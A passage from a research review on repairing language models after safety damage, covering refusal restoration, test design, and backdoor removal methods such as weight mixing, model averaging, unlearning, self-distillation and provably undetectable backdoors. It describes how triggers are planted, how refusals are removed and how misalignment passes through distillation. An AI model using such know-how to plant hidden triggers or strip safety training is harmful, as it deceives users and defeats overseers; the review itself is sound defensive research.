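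Two more training runs gave similar results, but the evidence is limited. The experimenter wrote 18 of the 26 test questions, and the eight standard ones showed almost no difference between the two prompts. Three questions accounted for nearly half of the effect. The default prompt also produced many more answers that were too incoherent to count, and including them narrowed the gap to 3.5% against 1.9%.

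The cause is unclear. Some of the conversations contain older answers that were not entirely harmless, and the training may also have weakened Qwen's original safety training. Applying the same repair to the aligned checkpoint tests for this side effect. If that checkpoint gets worse, the repair itself is the cause, because the checkpoint had no earlier damage.

### Further training after the repair

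A repair can also fail on the same prompts if someone fine-tunes the model again. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides an example. It started with a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals had been removed, and trained it to be safe using signals from the model's own hidden states.

The repair was unusually strong by other measures. When the researchers tried to remove refusals again with the same technique, the harmfulness scores of the best repaired versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.07, while the original Llama's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. Yet fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations undid the repair in all four versions tested, though it barely affected the original. A repair's resistance to one kind of change is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another.

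The original Llama lost its advantage when at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, scoring 0.82–0.86 compared with 0.66–0.87 for the repaired models. The researchers suggest that the repair was a small LoRA change that later training could easily override, but they did not test this.

Guo, Chen and colleagues offer a reason why a little training can do so much harm. They measured how sensitive a model's refusals are to small changes in its weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the equivalent sensitivity for answering science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Another small update could therefore disturb refusals far more than knowledge. It would be useful to know whether a repair lowers the sensitivity again, since a repaired model could refuse well and still be fragile.

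They also found that a few safety examples restored the refusals. Developers could therefore repair the model again after each round of fine-tuning, provided that repeated repairs don't gradually degrade it.

### Five rounds of damage and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a repair holds when training continues by damaging and repairing Llama 3.1 8B five times in a row. Each round used the same harmful questions for the damage and the same public safety data for the repair. Both steps used the preference-optimization method ORPO.

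Both the repairs and the attacks became less effective over the five rounds. The share of unsafe answers measured after each repair gradually rose, and the share measured after each attack gradually fell. General ability declined modestly. The model was apparently becoming harder to change in either direction, which would make another repair more difficult.

The choice of repair data made a large difference. With a weaker public dataset, the first repair reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the repairs stopped working, and the share of unsafe answers settled at about 77%. The best repair data reused the questions from the damaging training, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Even with this data, unsafe answers after repair rose gradually over successive rounds before levelling off.

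This experiment covers one model and one training method, and each round included deliberate damage. Ordinary fine-tuning with a light repair after each update might degrade the model much less. But the results give developers a reason to keep a copy of the model from before the first repair, and to start again from that copy instead of repairing the same model repeatedly.

### What an adequate test would include

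A good test would use several prompt templates, including the native one, a minimal one and at least one not used in the repair. It would compare each result with the aligned checkpoint's in the same template. It would also measure utility and over-refusal in all the templates, because utility can change sharply between them. With token-weighted training, for example, the Llama model scored 35.8% on its task in the native template but 0.1% in the minimal one.

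To detect changed values, the test would include harmless, open-ended questions of varying length. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changed the measured misalignment of two Qwen models, so a set of short questions may make a repair look better or worse than it is. If the repairer knows what data caused the damage, some questions should share that data's subject and format, and some should have the model act as an agent.

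Rare faults need many answers. If a fraction r of answers is bad, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer among n independent ones is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

At the 0.41% rate in the GPT-4o experiment, a tester who sampled 100 answers under the coding prompt would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 730 answers. Both figures are for a single cue, which the tester must already have guessed.

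Evaluators should also read the failed responses, because an average can hide how they failed. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model whose refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after training on medical consultations. SafeMERGE, the layer-by-layer merge, raised it to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss, in under five seconds. The recovery was uneven across 18 prompts. When asked about taking controlled drugs, the damaged model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, neither answering nor refusing. The repaired model clearly refused, an improvement that a count of harmful answers could easily miss.

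To test whether a repair lasts, the repairer can fine-tune the repaired model on a few hundred harmless examples and repeat all the measurements. The aligned checkpoint should go through the same training for comparison, since it may lose some safety too.

If deliberate attacks are a concern, testing should also include an attacker who knows how the repair works. Lee and colleagues restored refusals in four models after short fine-tuning by removing the two strongest directions of the weight change. They then showed that an attacker could defeat this repair by adapting the training. The first result showed that the repair worked across several models, but it didn't test resistance to attack because none of those models had been trained to evade the repair.

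The search for cues is the hardest part of the test to complete. Dubiński and colleagues found that cues can be very hard to predict. In one experiment, a system prompt used during training became a cue for an unwanted persona, and so did some prompts with the opposite meaning. A repairer who has the training data can look for features that distinguish the bad examples. Without that data, a clean result applies only to the prompts tested.

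## What can be done without an uncorrupted reference?

Most repairs copy something from a source the repairer trusts, so a flaw in that source can be copied into the repaired model. The table lists the main kinds of repair, ordered roughly from the strongest reference to the weakest.

| Kind of repair | What the repairer has to trust | What a corrupted reference would pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback, averaging or resetting weights | The aligned checkpoint's weights | Any fault in those weights, including ones nobody has noticed |
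| Adding a safety vector | The aligned weights and a matched unsafe model | Anything else that differs between the two models |
| Distillation or steering | An aligned model's outputs or hidden states | Its mistakes, and perhaps traits that don't show in its text |
| Retraining on safe answers | A dataset | Bad answers and the labellers' blind spots |
| Mixing in pre-trained weights | Clean pre-trained weights and a little clean data | Faults that someone planted during pre-training |
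| Merging suspect models | That the models have different faults | Any fault that most of them share |
| Further training on ordinary text | The text | Anything that someone planted in the text |
| Self-distillation | The model's own behaviour on some inputs | Nothing new, but any fault on those inputs stays |

Antidote, which deletes the weights most active on harmful text, is missing from the table because it copies nothing.

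Research on the weaker references deals mostly with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger, such as a rare word, so the model acts normally until the trigger appears. In this research, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. It doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests in general. The results still matter for other kinds of damage, because someone who doesn't know the trigger has to repair a fault they can't observe.

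### Clean weights that were never aligned

The pre-trained version of a model is often still available from its developer when no trusted fine-tuned version exists. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used such weights to clean BERT, a small language model from Google that people fine-tune to classify text. In their scenario, someone has downloaded a BERT model that an attacker fine-tuned and backdoored, and has only 64 clean sentences to train on. The repair has two steps:

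1. Keep a randomly chosen share ρ of the backdoored model's weights, and return all the others to their pre-trained values.
2. Fine-tune the mixture on the 64 sentences.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the embedding of a rare word, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Fine-tuning on a few sentences would hardly change that embedding. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each word by dividing the change in its embedding by the logarithm of the word's frequency, and reset the embeddings of the 200 highest-scoring words. In one model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1.

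With mixing, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 16.6%, averaged over seven attacks on a film-review classifier, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning on the 64 sentences without mixing left the ASR at 100%. Training the pre-trained model on those sentences gave an accuracy of only 76.1%, so the mixture kept most of the skill in the attacker's model. In the case examined, the best ρ was about 0.2, so the mixture kept that skill even with about four-fifths of the weights returned to their pre-trained values.

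The method was much weaker on a harder task, deciding whether a passage answers a question. One backdoor still worked 86.0% of the time after the repair. With 512 clean examples instead of 64, its success rate fell to 21.9%, but accuracy had dropped from 90.5% to 80.3%. When the researchers mapped the weights between the two models, they found a region with high accuracy and a low ASR in an easy case, but not in this one. More clean data helps because it lets training move the mixture somewhere else.

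Restoring refusals this way would be even harder. The pre-trained model never refused anything, so the second step would have to supply all of the result's safety. A single refusal did restore several damaged chat models, but they had been aligned before they were damaged, and this mixture would be mostly pre-trained.

### Averaging models that are all suspect

Merging can help even when no clean model is available, as Arora, He and colleagues found in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024). Suppose five models share a pre-trained ancestor and a task, but each has its own backdoor. Write model i as θ₀ + t + bᵢ, where θ₀ is the ancestor, t is the change that the task requires, and bᵢ is the change that carries the backdoor. The average of the five is

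θ₀ + t + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅)/5.

Averaging five models fine-tuned on the same task, each with a different backdoor, keeps the task change at full size but shrinks each backdoor to a fifth of its size. Averaging one backdoored model with one clean model only halves the backdoor, so by this reasoning, adding four more corrupted models weakens it more than adding one clean model.

The experiments agree. Arora and colleagues put five kinds of backdoor into separate BERT models for classifying film reviews. The table gives the ASR averaged over the five attacks:

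| Models in the average | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Each backdoored model alone | 95.0 |
| One backdoored, one clean | 51.3 |
| Five backdoored | 25.5 |
| Five backdoored, one clean | 23.1 |
| Clean model alone | 18.4 |

The clean model's attack success rate (ASR) is above zero because it sometimes misclassifies a review in the attacker's favour without any backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93% throughout. The method also worked on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B fine-tuned for the same task. In a more realistic test, the researchers averaged a backdoored model with random pairs of sentiment classifiers from a public site, whose training they knew little about, and the ASR again fell substantially.

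The models need the same architecture and task, and none should have changed much more than the others. When a backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean model paired with it for three, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time.

More important, the faults have to differ. If all five models contain the same fault b, their average is θ₀ + t + b, and merging doesn't remove it. This can easily happen without an attacker. Models fine-tuned from the same compromised model inherit its fault, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals whatever the task, so fine-tuned models have probably lost some of the same refusals. Merging may not cancel emergent misalignment either, since Li, Dai and colleagues found similar misalignment directions for bad medical and bad financial advice.

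*CleanGen* (2024) depends on the same assumption at run time. It looks for tokens to which the suspect model gives suspiciously high probabilities and replaces them with tokens from a second, less capable model. The second model can have its own backdoor, as long as it doesn't respond to the same trigger. For someone with no other model to merge, *Lethe* (2025) trains a clean one on less than a tenth of the training data and merges it with the backdoored model.

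### Ordinary text and nothing else

Further training on ordinary text needs no second model. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, backdoored models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters so that, for example, a single trigger word made them label any review as negative. About 500 steps of training on web text removed the backdoor, regardless of how long the attacker had trained it in. Pre-training had taken roughly 400,000 steps. Wikipedia articles and published books worked about as well as web text, and an attacker would find them harder to tamper with.

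Later studies are less encouraging. *Simulate and Eliminate* cites work at Anthropic in which neither training on good answers nor preference training removed backdoors from language models. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on clean text for 20 steps (about 84 million tokens), and the backdoors worked as well as before.

Clean text contains no triggers, so training on it doesn't directly correct how the model responds to one. The backdoor disappears only if training happens to disturb the weights that carry it. Kandpal and colleagues may have had an easy case, because their attack included a penalty that kept the weights close to the original model's, and a small change is easier to overwrite. They also trained for 25 times as many steps as Bouger and colleagues, though the amount of text in a step may have differed.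 Training on clean text alone is easy to try, but someone who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it removed the backdoor.

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Training on a known trigger corrects the triggered behaviour directly. Bouger and colleagues studied whether this correction spreads to triggers that the repairer doesn't know. They used six models with up to 8 billion parameters, each with eight backdoors. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and the planted behaviours included switching to French, describing something negative, writing in capitals and printing a fixed sentence. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation.

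Removing one backdoor often removed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the trigger for German, capitals or lower case also stopped the trigger for French. But the two backdoors that printed a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of all the other kinds, with an average attack success rate near 100%. In a family of models with two language-switching backdoors from pre-training, removing one also removed the other.

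The researchers explain the pattern by comparing how each removal changes the model's activations. For each removal, they list the average change in each component of the model when it reads a given trigger. The distance between two removals is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the surviving ASR was 0.93 on average, so a removal that changed the model in nearly the same way as the targeted removal usually worked too. But a repairer can't use this distance to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because calculating it requires a run in which someone has already removed that backdoor on purpose.

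Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant backdoors and then unlearn them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. *Backdoor Collapse* does this to models that are already compromised. It found that the planted and unknown backdoors gather in the same part of the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning the model to respond normally then reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%. However, all the triggers in Bouger and colleagues' study had the same form, so the models may simply have learned to ignore three odd words in a row. A trigger that looks like ordinary language could survive.

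Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant backdoors for a different purpose, to learn where a model stores them:

1. Make two copies of the suspect model. Train one on clean data, and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor.
2. Subtract the first copy's weights from the second's. Both copies contain the attacker's backdoor, so it largely cancels, and the difference mainly reflects the new one.
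3. Repeat this six times with different data, triggers and behaviours.
4. Score each channel (a group of weights that together handle one internal feature) by how much it changed on average and how similar its changes were across the six pairs.
5. Reset the highest-scoring channels of the suspect model to random values, 3% of them in one model and 8% in another, and fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

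The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for two backdoors planted with a standard trigger-word attack. One made Llama 2 chat models write with a particular sentiment, and the other made them refuse harmless requests.

| Backdoor and model size | No repair | Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 7B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 18.6 | 2.5 |
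| Sentiment, 13B | 79.7 | 79.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Refusal, 7B | 98.9 | 100.0 | 59.1 | 7.5 |
| Refusal, 13B | 100.0 | 98.5 | 83.7 | 30.2 |

This is a strong result for a method that needs neither the trigger nor a clean model, although the larger model kept a substantial part of its refusal backdoor. The repaired 7B sentiment model averaged 63.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the clean model. It scored 17.6% on GSM8K's maths problems, up from 13.6% after the attack but still below the clean model's 23.0%.

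Step 4 assumes that channels which change in the same way for very different backdoors carry a general mechanism. In a test of the scoring rule, ranking channels by the size of their changes alone gave an ASR of 10.3%, adding the similarity score gave 10.7%, and using similarity alone gave 77.0%. Using several pairs helped, since a single pair left an ASR of 40.9%. The method probably works by finding the channels that any backdoor tends to change most, so it depends on the attacker's backdoor resembling the repairer's.

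### The model as its own teacher

A backdoored model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, so its own ordinary answers can serve as the reference. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, build a repair on this. Masked diffusion models start from an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many tokens at once, instead of writing from left to right. The method first looks for the trigger in incoming prompts, then trains the model to ignore it:

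1. Blank out one token of the prompt and measure how much the predicted answer changes. This is the token's influence.
2. Calculate m/(m + c), where c is the probability that the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. A high value means that the token doesn't fit its surroundings.
3. Multiply the two numbers. If the highest product in a prompt exceeds a threshold, which the repairer sets using clean prompts, treat that token as the trigger.
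4. Freeze a copy of the model as the teacher. Give the teacher clean prompts, and train the student to make the same predictions when the trigger is present.

If m is 0.001, a word that suits its context (c = 0.1) scores 0.01 in the second step, while a trigger with c = 0.0001 scores 0.91. Using both numbers avoids flagging words that are important but natural, or odd but harmless.

The loss in step 4 is

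KL(teacher without trigger ‖ student with trigger) + KL(teacher without trigger ‖ student without trigger).

The second term keeps the student's answers to clean prompts from changing. Training used 512 prompts without any written answers. Across 40 backdoored models, the average ASR fell from 95% to 1%, while the quality of ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the backdoors that switched off safe behaviour, the ASR fell from 87–89% to 4–5%. The detection steps rely on filling in blanks anywhere in a prompt, which a left-to-right model can't do directly. The training step doesn't, so it should work on ordinary language models if someone finds the trigger another way.

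This route needs inputs on which the model still behaves well. Student and teacher start out identical, so the loss's second term is zero and the first measures only the difference that the trigger makes. If the model behaves equally badly with and without the trigger, both terms are zero and training changes nothing. This happens with a model that has lost its refusals altogether, because it answers a plainly worded harmful request just as it answers any other.

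A prompt can sometimes bring out the missing behaviour. SafeReAct, for example, gives its pruned teacher a safety reminder. Models with conditional misalignment seem better suited to this approach because they already behave well on most prompts, but the repairer would first have to find the cue that makes them misbehave.

### Faults that a teacher passes on unseen

When the teacher is a different model, reading its answers may not show whether they are safe to train on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or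 written reasoning from a misaligned teacher. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern specific to one network's weights rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode.

The second half of Askin and colleagues' study tests this with data much closer to what a repairer would use. The researchers made teacher models misaligned by training them on bad medical or sports answers. The teachers then responded to harmless prompts on other subjects, a judge model removed the misaligned responses, and aligned student models learned from the rest. The study compared three ways of learning: imitating the teacher's answers, matching its probabilities for every possible next token, and having the teacher score the student's own answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Llama 3.1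 8B, averaged over four teachers. The figure was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| How the student learned | Varied harmless prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| Matching probabilities | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Teacher scores the student's answers | 67.2 | 24.5 |

In the last row, none of the student's training text was written by the teacher. Filtering out the student's own misaligned answers during training, which removed 15–20% of them on another model, did not change the result. Misalignment still rose to 21.8% in a further test, where the students were given the correct published solutions to the maths problems and only the probabilities came from the teacher.

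Repairing a model by distillation could spread a fault if someone has tampered with the supposedly aligned checkpoint, because the checkpoint's probabilities can carry the fault even when every sentence in the training data looks fine. Distillation can also undo damage. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back almost to the original level of alignment, even when the training text was the bad data that had caused the damage. Askin and colleagues suggest that recovery is easier than corruption because the models had received extensive safety training before the experiment.

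Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They repeated the number experiment with different LoRA ranks, which set how many directions the learned change to each weight matrix can have. Qwen 2.5 7B normally mentions wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but 22.0% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the system prompt. When the student was trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested without one, the rank-32 figure was only 12.9%.

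These results suggest that a trait is less likely to spread by accident through unrelated data. They are weaker evidence about repair, because they concern preferences for animals, trees and bands, and because Askin and colleagues found large effects with ordinary answers. But Askin and colleagues also trained with LoRA, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have protected the students.

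A repairer who is unsure whether a teacher is corrupted can reduce the risk by choosing one with a different base model from the student's and by testing the student with the system prompt used in its training. Using very little data should also help, because a corrupted teacher can pass on far less through a one-sentence refusal than through thousands of long answers, though none of these studies tested this inference.

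### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods would be easier to trust if a test could confirm that a model has no backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test can confirm this.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key produce a code for any message that anyone can verify but nobody else can forge. The attacker adds a check to a normal classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the modified classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers as before. To find an input on which the modified classifier differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. If secure signatures exist, as cryptographers generally assume, no efficient procedure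 can do that by querying the model. Someone who could inspect the weights might still notice the check.

The second construction withstands inspection too, but only for very simple models. In one such model, called random Fourier features, the input passes through a layer of randomly chosen waves, and training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The attacker trains the model correctly but draws the random waves from a subtly skewed distribution. The proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest model, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption, is hard to solve.

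Neither proof describes how language models usually acquire backdoors. The construction in the first adds a check to an existing model, so it could in principle apply to a language model, but the attacker would have to build signature verification into the network. The second covers classifiers with one random layer, whereas training adjusts every layer of a language model. The backdoors in the experiments came from ordinary training on poisoned examples, and nothing guarantees that they are undetectable. Still, the theorems rule out a general test for certifying that a model is clean, so a repair for the worst case has to work even if no one finds a fault.

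### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible. The idea is easiest to see when inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer f(x) is whether some fixed but unknown selection of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Let x ⊕ r be the string obtained by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one. The correct answers then satisfy

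f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r).

The repairer can get the answer for x without showing x to the suspect model. They choose a random string r, ask the model for its answers to x ⊕ r and to r, and combine the two. Each query is a uniformly random string, so it contains the attacker's trigger only by chance. If the model is wrong on 1% of all strings, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of r makes an error very unlikely. This prevents a backdoor from having an effect, but the repairer never learns whether there was one.

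The paper extends this to more general problems. If the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, one method corrects the model's answer to one input at a time. If a small number of wave-like patterns describe the correct answers well, another method can build a new model without the backdoor, though this takes more computation. Both methods only need to query the suspect model. They rely on a property of the correct answers, which an attacker who controls the model can't change.

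The equation above has no obvious counterpart in language. A counterpart would have to combine a request with random text so that good responses to two random-looking prompts revealed the good response to the original. Randomly rewording a prompt is loosely analogous and might remove a trigger that is an exact word, but it would not remove a cue in the prompt's subject, such as the fish dishes that became a cue in Dubiński and colleagues' recipe experiment.

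### What has to come from outside the model

No method can restore good behaviour from the weights alone, because identifying a fault requires outside information about which behaviour was intended. Two companies could have identical copies of a model that refuses to discuss a certain medicine, one because the company trained it to refuse under a court order, the other because an attacker planted the behaviour. A procedure that receives only the weights will make the same change to both models, so it must be wrong for one of them.

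Using the model's usual behaviour as the standard, and treating rare behaviour tied to specific inputs as suspicious, works for a planted trigger word but also flags refusal. An aligned model answers most prompts and declines a small set with a particular feature, which is the same pattern a backdoor produces. A repair that broke every such link between input and behaviour would make the model less safe. The benchmarks that Li and Kim use to measure utility contain no harmful requests, so they can't show whether the repaired models also refuse less.

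Restoring lost refusals can take very little outside information. Lee and colleagues found that compromised models still represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, so the repairer mainly has to specify which kind the model should refuse, and a single refusal may be enough. Repairing changed values takes more information, because someone has to decide what a good answer to an open-ended question looks like. Even a perfect judge of answers may not help with an unknown backdoor, because the trigger may never come up in testing and the judge would then never see the model misbehave. The repairer then has to assume something about the attack, for example that other models don't have the same backdoor or that it resembles ones the repairer can plant.
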